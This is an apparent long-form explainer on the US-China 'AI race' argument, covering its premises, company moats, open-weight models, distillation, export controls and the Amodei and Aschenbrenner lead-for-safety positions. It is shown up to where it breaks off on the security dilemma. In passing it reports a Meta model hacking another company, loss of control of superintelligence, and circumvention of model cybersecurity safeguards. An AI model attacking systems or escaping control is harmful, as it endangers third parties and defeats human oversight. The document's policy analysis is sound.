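# Does competition with China justify less caution in AI? The race argument, company moats and open-weight models

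## What the race argument says, and how moats and open models enter it

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and for most of a decade American officials and technology executives have described them as being in a race. Many of them make the race argument, which is that because China is competing to lead in AI, the United States should accept less caution than it otherwise would. "Caution" here means testing, safeguards, security, delay and regulation that lower the risk of harm from AI but take time or money. The "frontier" means the most capable AI models at a given time, and a country's "lead" is the number of months by which its best models are ahead of the other country's.

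Politicians in both major American parties have made this argument. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collected examples in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, though they reject the argument. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the P.R.C. is China). Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, held that in military AI "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals people intended it to have.

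### Four premises and a conclusion

None of these speakers gives the whole argument. It needs four premises:

1. China is trying to get ahead in the AI that matters.
2. Being ahead brings a large and lasting advantage.
3. Caution costs enough time to lose the lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the added risk of haste.

So the United States should accept less caution.

All four premises are matters of degree, and so is the conclusion. For example, premise 3 could be true of a year's pause but false of a week's testing, in which case the argument would count against the pause but not the testing.

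Premise 1 is about intentions, and it is vague until someone specifies which kind of AI matters. A government can spend heavily on factory robots without trying to build a machine smarter than any person.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sums up premise 2. The strongest version of the premise starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Such an AI could help to build a better AI, which could build a better one again, until the result was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A lead of a few months might then grow into a gap that nobody could close. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that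 its holder could dominate all rivals. The writer Dan Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts that anyone will get one. He argues that Chinese developers are not years behind, and that the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself either. The premise is weaker still if AI turns out to be an ordinary important technology. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison perhaps got rich from it, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country has electricity today.

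Caution loses the lead only if the delays add up to more than the lead, so nobody can judge Premise 3 without both figures. If the lead were eight months, for example, and testing a new model properly took two, the United States would still be six months ahead after the test, provided its rival kept the same pace. Some precautions don't shorten the lead at all. Guarding a model against theft is a safety measure that also helps the United States stay ahead.

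Premise 4 compares whatever harm China's government would do with a lead to the added risk from haste. The added risk is how much haste increases the chance of accidents, misuse, war or loss of control over AI. Someone who thinks advanced AI is equally dangerous at any speed will count the added risk as small, even if they think the total risk is large.

The closest published version of these premises is in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which reconstructs the case for racing before criticizing it. The paper identifies four assumptions behind that case: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage; and some other country is racing or probably will. It defines racing strictly: a country races if its decisions about frontier AI come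 mainly from the goal of reaching AGI first, so that it avoids whatever would slow it down and tries to slow down its competitors. The race argument does not require racing in this sense, since a person can want somewhat less caution without wanting to give up everything for speed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also show why racing can look unavoidable. On the racers' view, they write, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by a choice that leaves both worse off. Here is their table with the two countries filled in, the American payoff first:

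| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back; if China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing either way, and China can reason identically, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Only the order of the numbers matters, but that order is disputed. If a race between the two were so dangerous that both came out below 0, holding back would be better for the United States even if China raced.

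### Three races under one name

"The race" can mean the contest to build AGI first, to put AI to military use, or to get the rest of the world to adopt one country's models, chips and software. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five races, because they separate adoption at home from adoption abroad and add a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid.

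Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is losing the contest to build AGI but winning on adoption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that China's top models were several months or more behind the American frontier (Chan (2026), *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). By his account, Qwen has overtaken Llama, the rival family from the American company Meta, in popularity among free models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Being ahead in either contest doesn't necessarily mean being ahead in military use, which depends on getting working systems to officers and analysts. A weaker model in daily service can count for more than a stronger one delayed in procurement. Kahl and Mitre, writing in 2025, thought China had a structural advantage at moving commercial technology into its armed forces.

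These meanings lead to opposite policies on selling advanced chips to China, which is foolish if the goal is AGI but can look like a way to win if the goal is adoption. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this split through two administrations. President Biden's officials, worried about AGI, cut China off from the best chips. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and argued that it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to push China to build its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed.

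How much caution sets a country back also depends on which race it is in. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to AGI that ends within a few years with a marathon of diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy. Two months of extra testing could matter a great deal in the sprint but hardly at all in the marathon. So the race argument works only if all four premises are about the same race. For example, China's wish to lead in adoption is poor evidence that it is trying to reach AGI first.

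### Weights, open models, distillation and moats

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds data to the model, compares its output with the desired output, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights. For a frontier model, this takes an enormous amount of compute, meaning chips and the electricity to run them, but copying the finished file takes almost none. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model.

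The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the company's own website, app, or application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. Most top American models are closed. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and then, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) explains, run it on their own computers, study it and modify it for their needs. Many people call such models "open source", although the training data and code may stay secret. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers release many of their best models as open-weight models. American companies release open models too. Chan lists some from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, and many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's open Llama.

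Keeping a closed model's weights private does not fully protect it, because other developers can use distillation: they send the stronger model many questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has accused three Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Arbel and Tokson put the total at more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chan considers such campaigns serious but thinks they improve a model only to a limited extent. He does not think they fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese labs also publish innovations of their own.

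Ideas spread even more easily. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Sometimes rivals only need to know that something can work. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI was secretive about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth investing in, and four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning model, R1.

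Investors use the word "moat" for whatever lets a company keep its customers and prices despite competition, such as a better product, cheaper compute, or customers who find it a nuisance to switch. A senior Google engineer once titled an internal memo "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI".

### What copying does to the argument

A company's moat and a country's lead both depend, in part, on how long others take to match a new model. If a Chinese developer matches an American model within months and gives the weights away, the American company can no longer charge much for its model, and the United States loses the lead that model gave it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman consider this possibility in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay reprinted on the site Kritik Bakis. If catching up is easy, they expect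 many AI companies to fail because copying by rivals erodes their profits, and the advantage of reaching the frontier first to be short-lived.

This directly challenges premise 2, since an advantage that rivals erase in months does not last. The argument could still hold, because a few months might be enough to do something irreversible. Sullivan and Feldman grant that a country would be vulnerable even if a rival were alone at the frontier only briefly.

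The effect both supports and weakens premise 3. If the United States leads by two months, a three-month delay puts it behind, which helps the race argument. But a developer that relies on distillation cannot copy models that do not exist yet, so if the American frontier slows by three months, that developer slows too, and the gap may barely change. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems. How far they are right depends on how much of China's progress is imitation, because a lab that does its own research will keep advancing during an American delay.

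Company moats and national leads don't always go together. OpenAI could lose half its customers to Google without shortening the United States' lead at all. Hardware is also much harder to copy than models. Arbel and Tokson themselves point to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits on chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because of huge investment and manufacturing skill that can't be learned from a paper. A country could therefore hold a long lead in chips even if none of its AI companies had a moat around its models.

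### Chronology, 2017 to 2026

- **July 2017:** China's State Council released a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the words of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).
- **October 2022:** The United States imposed export controls, legal limits on selling technology abroad, on the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and commentators in China, Stanford HAI recalls, asked why such breakthroughs were not happening there.
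- **January 2025:** DeepSeek released R1 on the same day that President Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.
- **July 2025:** The White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race".
- **March 2026:** China released a five-year plan with a cautious line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence", as Transformer translates it.
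- **September 2026:** After a summit in Washington the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).
- **October 2026:** China's commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, as reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

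### Four positions

People who argue for speed accept all four premises, and the Trump administration's Action Plan is the official statement of their case. Others, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, want the United States to stay ahead, chiefly by denying China advanced chips, and then use some of the months it has gained to make AI safe. Sceptics such as Arbel and Tokson hold that the race is largely a story because AI competition has no finish line, and some sceptics add that China's government is not trying to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races may be overtaken anyway, may set off a war, and may help to build an AI that no country controls. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race, though they do not go as far as saying that racing is worse than losing.

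## The case for speed

The Trump administration published its case for speed in July 2025 as America's AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI and gives a reason to care who wins: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap the economic and military benefits. According to Arbel and Tokson and Transformer, the plan would:

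- remove regulatory barriers to AI and cut "red tape";
- discourage states from regulating AI;
- delete references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks;
- fast-track data centers and other infrastructure;
- speed up the government's own purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department.

Removing regulations and discouraging state laws could directly reduce caution, whereas building data centers faster does not remove any safety tests. The main federal safety rule, which required AI companies to report basic safety information, had already ended when President Biden's executive order was revoked.

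### A war, a rivalry and a market

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the military case for speed in a strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued on January 9. He argues that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future", and concludes that "speed wins". He wants the military to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the obstacles to remove, and he tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

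The reasoning is that no perfect system is available, so a soldier has to compare an imperfect one with whatever the enemy has. Hegseth also expects the systems to improve with use. Operators would report problems within days, and developers would release updates faster than an enemy could adapt.

The political version is about who would have power over whom. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation that Transformer quotes, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Alex Karp, who runs the defense contractor Palantir, thinks either America or its adversaries will own AI. Vice President Vance fears dependence on "P.R.C.-mediated A.I." If Americans got their news, software and medical advice through Chinese models, China's government could influence what the models told them, or threaten to cut them off.

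David Sacks argued in terms of markets, saying that America wins if the world runs on its technology. He also objected to rules that apply to only one side. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, he said that Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

### What Trump and Zuckerberg said in 2026

Trump used this argument on May 21, 2026, when he called off the signing of an order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to WRTV's *Trump delays AI order signing, cites concern over US tech edge* (2026). The policy analyst Lizzi Lee doubted that the order threatened the lead. She said in The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026) that a light review, limited to national security, probably would not slow the leading American labs much.

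In June Trump signed an order that lets companies choose whether the government reviews their new models. But that same month, the White House banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the White House had to use export control law because the US has no safety law specific to AI. So even this administration will accept a delay when a danger looks immediate.

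On September 12 Amodei of Anthropic called on the leading companies to slow down together, and several rivals, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, agreed. Trump replied the next day with his slogan about whoever wins AI and suggested that winning would help with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given a reason it might help, saying that the real threat to AI safety is another country setting the global standard.

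Vance was more guarded. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that he told reporters the administration was "concerned" about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly", but that companies begging for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse" to him. Sacks told the companies that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

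On September 29 Trump promised he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. The same day, he and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of the companies' technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the accord to Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

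Zuckerberg had written the most detailed case for speed that August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", and a policy that delayed American releases by a month could put the country's leadership at risk. He thinks falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a bigger and longer-lasting security problem than any specific problem that comes up while developing it.

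Zuckerberg does propose some caution. Companies would give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and lend it engineers so that officials could find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the finished model came out. He also says that Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for its releases. But he did not join the September calls to slow down. Rugaber and colleagues list him, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, among the executives who played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

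### An authoritarian lead might be permanent

The strongest argument for speed starts with what an authoritarian government could do with a lasting lead in AI. Dictators have always needed other people to read the mail, make the arrests and fire on the crowd, and sometimes those people refuse. An AI that could do this work could be built to obey, and the government would have less reason to fear coups and strikes. It could also sell the system to other governments. If it had the strongest army as well, no outside power could force it to change.

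A democracy with the same lead might abuse it too. Zuckerberg warns that any government could become tyrannical if it had too much power over individuals. But a democracy has elections, courts and a free press that might correct the abuse, while China's government has much less to restrain it.

Defenders of speed can then argue that moving too slowly is a worse mistake than moving too fast, because America can repair the damage from accidents but might never regain a lost lead. Suppose that a three-month delay raised the chance of a permanent Chinese lead from 20% to 25%, and lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 4%. The delay would do more harm than good unless the catastrophe were more than two and a half times as bad as a permanent Chinese lead.

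These numbers are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. Losing control of a superintelligence could be at least as permanent as a dictatorship, and it could kill far more people. So haste can be corrected later if a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but not if it causes the accidents that worry Amodei most. Defenders of speed can reasonably reply that American caution only reduces the risk from American models. If a less careful Chinese developer built the same thing three months later, the delay might only have changed which country's model caused the catastrophe.

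### Rules add up, and only some people obey them

Short delays from separate safety rules can add up. A month of testing, three weeks of government review and two weeks of legal work take slightly more than two months if they happen one after another, which would use up the whole lead that Zuckerberg considers so valuable. A Chinese developer would not have to follow these American rules unless it wanted to sell in the United States. The lead may also be shorter than two months. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote in July that it had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new releases by Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

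This does not fit well with Trump's repeated claim that the United States is leading "by a lot", since a country that is far ahead can wait a month and still lead. A defender could answer that America is ahead because it has not slowed down, and that nobody can measure the lead well enough to know how much delay is safe. That is a reason to keep a margin, but not to refuse every delay however large the lead is.

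The calculation also counts every delay as a delay to research. If a company waits a month to release a finished model, its researchers can spend that month using the model and training the next one. The company loses a month of sales, and its country loses a month in the contest for users, but the contest to build AGI may hardly change. Zuckerberg's warning is about releases, so it applies better to the contest for users than to the contest to build AGI. Lost sales do eventually affect research, because sales help pay for it.

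The steps can also overlap. Under Zuckerberg's checkpoint plan, the government would study a model while the company was still training it, so the review might add no time.

Some defenders of speed also fear that rules only accumulate, because each one gains supporters who resist its repeal. That may be true of statutes, but Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI without needing Congress.

### Use as a way of making models safer

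Testers cannot imagine everything that millions of people will do with a model, so some flaws will appear only after release. Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source software has turned out more secure because anyone can read the code, so more people find and fix its weaknesses. He expects the same of AI. He thinks the most dangerous kind of AI system is one that only its developer can use, because no other system can check it. If he is right, a delay would also harm safety, because it would postpone the discovery of flaws and leave defenders without the newest tools.

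Zuckerberg argues that people will not trust an AI agent with their private affairs if it works against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinize such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But an agent that serves its user perfectly can still be dangerous to everyone else, for example if the user is a thief. He answers that the police, the armed forces and other defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models.

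Learning from use works well when failures are frequent, small and easy to notice. If a model writes faulty spreadsheet formulas, users will complain and the developer can correct it within days. It works less well when the failures harm other people. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that Zuckerberg's essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

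Relying on users to report problems after release works worst when the first failure could be enormous. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg says that there are few precedents to judge the risk by, and that developers should change their strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. He would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, and he would speed up the approval of new medicines. Those are sensible precautions, but the first harmful example could be a pandemic. For such dangers, tests before release are more useful than user reports afterwards. A company can also test a model and then release it to a small group before everyone else.

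### One country and fifty sets of rules

A company that offers a model over the internet usually offers it in every state. If the states pass different laws, the company must either build several versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere. A large company can hire more lawyers, but a small one may give up. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". The lobbyist is one of many who have used China as a reason to block state AI laws.

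This is a good argument for one national rule, but it doesn't show how strict that rule should be. A strict federal standard would end the patchwork as completely as a weak one, and Altman said in September that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements". Blocking the state laws without passing a federal one would leave companies with no binding rules of this kind. The patchwork argument doesn't justify that, because it doesn't show that the rules' drawbacks outweigh their benefits.

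### How much haste each version supports

Hegseth's memorandum supports adopting existing models quickly. His 30 days begin when a company releases a model to the public, so the company could test it for six months beforehand and the Pentagon could still meet his deadline. The deadline does put the military's own testing at risk. His statement about imperfect alignment also covers very different jobs. One of his projects would give AI to three million civilian and military personnel, and another would build agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. An error in the kill chain could kill the wrong people or start a war, which is far worse than losing an afternoon to an error in a supply form. Hegseth could reply that adopting weapons too slowly also loses wars, and that his board cannot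 waive safeguards set by statute. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the same trade-off suits every use.

The political version of the argument gives the best reason to want a lead but is the least specific about how to keep one. Fear of Chinese dominance is a reason to support export controls as well as speed, and it is compatible with some safety measures. House Speaker Mike Johnson, for example, fears losing the American edge but still wants "some guardrails".

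The market version does the least to justify weaker safety testing. Sacks wants the world to choose American technology, and a bank or a hospital choosing an AI system will ask whether it makes mistakes, leaks data or does things nobody asked it to do. Testing helps a developer give good answers. Arbel and Tokson argue that, instead of racing, the United States could lead by offering the most capable, safest and most reliable AI.

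Defenders can reply that customers want more than reliability. Many will take a free model that is good enough today over a better one next quarter, and they may not bother to switch after building products on it. Customers also can't easily see how carefully a developer has tested for rare disasters, so they may not pay extra for that testing. If reliability does sell, companies will provide it without a law. Sacks adds that companies already have another reason to be careful, because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products make a damaging cyberattack possible.

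That reply works for ordinary faults, where the buyer suffers the harm or the victim can sue, but it fails for the largest ones. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster that costs a hundred times its value. If customers don't pay for protection against rare disasters, the market will not supply enough of it, which is the usual reason for safety rules.

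Zuckerberg allows for more caution than his warning about a single month suggests. He writes that American labs may sometimes extend their lead by more than a few months, and that when they do, taking more time over new risks "may lead to safer solutions."

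## The case for building a lead and spending it on safety

Zuckerberg treats a longer lead as good luck that would leave more time for safety. Others want the United States to build one deliberately. They agree with the advocates of speed that the race is real and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But they also think the AI that American companies are building could cause a catastrophe, so they want a lead of enough months to stop and deal with that danger.

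The best-known version is the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become more isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the competition.

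That essay is mostly about which governments end up with the most power. Amodei connected a US lead to safety in February 2025, in an interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk. He called the race argument against safety laws "absolutely correct" when the two countries are nearly even. But if the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months making its own systems safe and still lead. He added that the plan "may be futile".

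A country can get ahead by going faster or by holding its rival back, but going faster leaves less time for careful work. Amodei therefore relies mainly on export controls, although he expects America to need some acceleration. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

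In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed requiring outside testers to check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe airplane.

### Aschenbrenner's version

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness". He had worked there on controlling AI smarter than people. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI by about 2027, vastly superhuman AI about a year later, and a decisive military advantage for whoever had it. He also thought nobody yet knew how to control such systems reliably. He called the problem solvable but said "things could easily go off the rails" while AI is rapidly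 improving itself, according to the chapter summaries reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *Article*. He wanted a margin of "years, not months" for that period, according to the reading notes *AGI as National Security*.

Aschenbrenner worried a great deal that a spy would copy the weights of an American AGI, which would wipe out the lead in a day and leave the thief free to drop the safeguards. He therefore wanted the companies to join a government-led project with security strong enough to keep out foreign states.

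Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten security as AI advanced, but it loosened export controls.

### What a pause costs

Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of their Chinese rival and all of them pause for three months. If the rival makes all its progress independently, their lead shrinks to four months.

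Now suppose that half the rival's progress comes from copying the leader. During the pause the leader produces nothing new to copy, so the rival moves at half speed and gains only a month and a half, leaving a lead of five and a half months. In general, a pause shortens the lead by the length of the pause multiplied by the share of the rival's progress that doesn't come from copying.

These numbers are invented, and the second case slightly understates how much of its lead the leader would lose. A rival seven months behind has not yet copied everything the leader has released, so it could keep copying after the pause began. The leader would lose between one and a half and three months.

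Export controls can slow a rival enough for the leader to pause every year and keep its lead. For example, if a chip shortage limited the rival to nine months' worth of progress a year, the leader could pause for three months each year without its lead shrinking.

In his example, Amodei assumed a two-year lead, but in May 2026 Anthropic put the best American models "at least several months" ahead, and some estimates are lower. A six-month pause could use up all of that lead if Chinese developers worked independently, so his plan needs a much longer one.

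### How chip controls are meant to work

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that building AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. On this view, export controls can work even if some chips are smuggled. He wrote that smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but can hardly hide a hundred billion. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips did not worry him much, because the controls were never meant to stop purchases of that size.

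Developers also need chips to test new ideas. Anthropic argues that a chip shortage slows the discovery of better methods as well as the training of bigger models, so China cannot make up for the shortage with better methods alone.

The rules have changed repeatedly as companies found gaps and presidents changed their minds:

- **October 2022:** The first controls limited chips that combined great computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the result, the H800. Developers soon found ways to train models with slower links.
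- **October 2023:** The Biden administration banned the H800 too. It also required a license to send controlled chips to a Chinese company's operations anywhere in the world. Nvidia could still sell the H20, which is poor for training models but good for running them.
- **January 2025:** Biden's "AI Diffusion Rule" extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce some of the rule's requirements.
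- **2025:** The Trump administration blocked the H20 and then allowed it again. Phenomenal World (2025) credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time.
- **January 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip. The bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export office, had presumed that it would refuse to license such chips for China. It now decides case by case, and a seller may ship China no more than half as many as it ships to American customers.

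The law left a large gap because it covered selling chips but not renting them out. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

On November 16, 2026, the administration moved to close the gap by requiring overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

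The same page cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is roughly a million chips. If the estimate is right, smuggling has reached a scale that Amodei thought might be physically difficult.

Enforcement also depends on diplomacy. The government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A lead that depends on export controls can shrink if a president puts other goals with China ahead of enforcing them.

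### The case for selling China chips

Huang and Sacks think the controls are a mistake, because they would rather keep China dependent on American chips.

Their argument is strong if the competition lasts for decades. Engineers write software for the chips they have, so Chinese engineers with Nvidia chips will keep adding to the software that makes Nvidia's products useful. Huawei, which makes China's best AI chips, will have fewer customers to pay for its next design. The sales also fund American research, and if China relied on American chips, it would have to worry about losing them. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that Biden's restrictions pushed Chinese firms to build their own supply chain.

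Amodei told Schneider that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the decisive period to come between 2026 and 2030, so he called 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant". In January 2026 he compared selling China the chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Scott Alexander doubts that China would stay dependent on American chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he argues that its government is determined to be self-sufficient, so it would buy American chips while developing its own. He cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the sales then under discussion would cut America's compute advantage over China from 10–30x to about 2x. He adds that some people who warn that safety rules would lose America the race also want to sell China the chips, which he thinks would hurt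 America's chances far more.

China's dependence on American chips is useful only if the United States can cut it off, and chips that China has bought will go on working for years. Amodei himself told Schneider that America could instantly "yank the access" to rented chips, although the customer would keep any model it had already trained. So people who want China to depend on American chips should prefer renting to selling. American policy in late 2026 is nearly the reverse, since it has opened a way to sell the H200 but restricts rentals.

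Nvidia earns money from the sales, and Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but neither fact shows who is right. The answer depends mostly on when AGI arrives. If it comes by 2030, the chips China lacks now matter more than the ones it may make later. If it takes until 2045, the controls may have lost American companies a huge market and helped create a strong competitor. Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, and the case for the controls depends on similar assumptions.

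### Whether the leader would stop

A lead gives its holder time to be cautious, but the holder may prefer to use that time for something else. Amodei told Schneider that America could use it to make its systems safe, but he also wrote in his essay on DeepSeek that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI. The leader would gain most from that process by running it at full speed. Aschenbrenner expected things to go wrong at that same stage, so the leader would have to give up the most power to pause when a pause would be most useful for safety.

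Quartz reads Amodei's January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", as conceding that AI is so valuable that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Trump's position is some evidence for this, since he says the United States leads "by a lot" and still refuses to slow down.

The leader might also not know when to stop. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on the same essay, discusses a scenario in which one model is mostly safe and its successor is not. Developers would have no evidence of the problem until they built the successor. This is a good reason to require tests of every powerful model, as Amodei now proposes, instead of waiting for signs of danger. A law would also take the decision away from the company that profits from going ahead, though the government enforcing it would feel some of the same temptation.

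Competition at home makes it even harder for one company to stop. Suppose the leading American company is seven months ahead of China and the second is six months ahead. The leader can pause alone for only one month before its American rival catches up. If it pauses for three, it ends up two months behind. The country is still six months ahead of China, but it has gained hardly any safety because the second company never stopped.

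Amodei answers that a law can bind every American company at once, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. That is a good answer, but Congress has not passed such a law. The accord the leading companies signed in September is voluntary, so a company that keeps to it still has to trust its competitors to do the same.

### Whether controls provoke the effort they are meant to prevent

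*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. It argues that by stressing hostility toward China, he makes the danger he fears more likely. China's leaders can read that the coalition would seek military superiority and wants them to stop competing, and they could reasonably respond by putting more money into AI and chips. Amodei says he wants to deny China military dominance, and that everyone should enjoy AI's benefits in medicine and science. But under his plan the coalition would decide what to share, and China would have to trust it.

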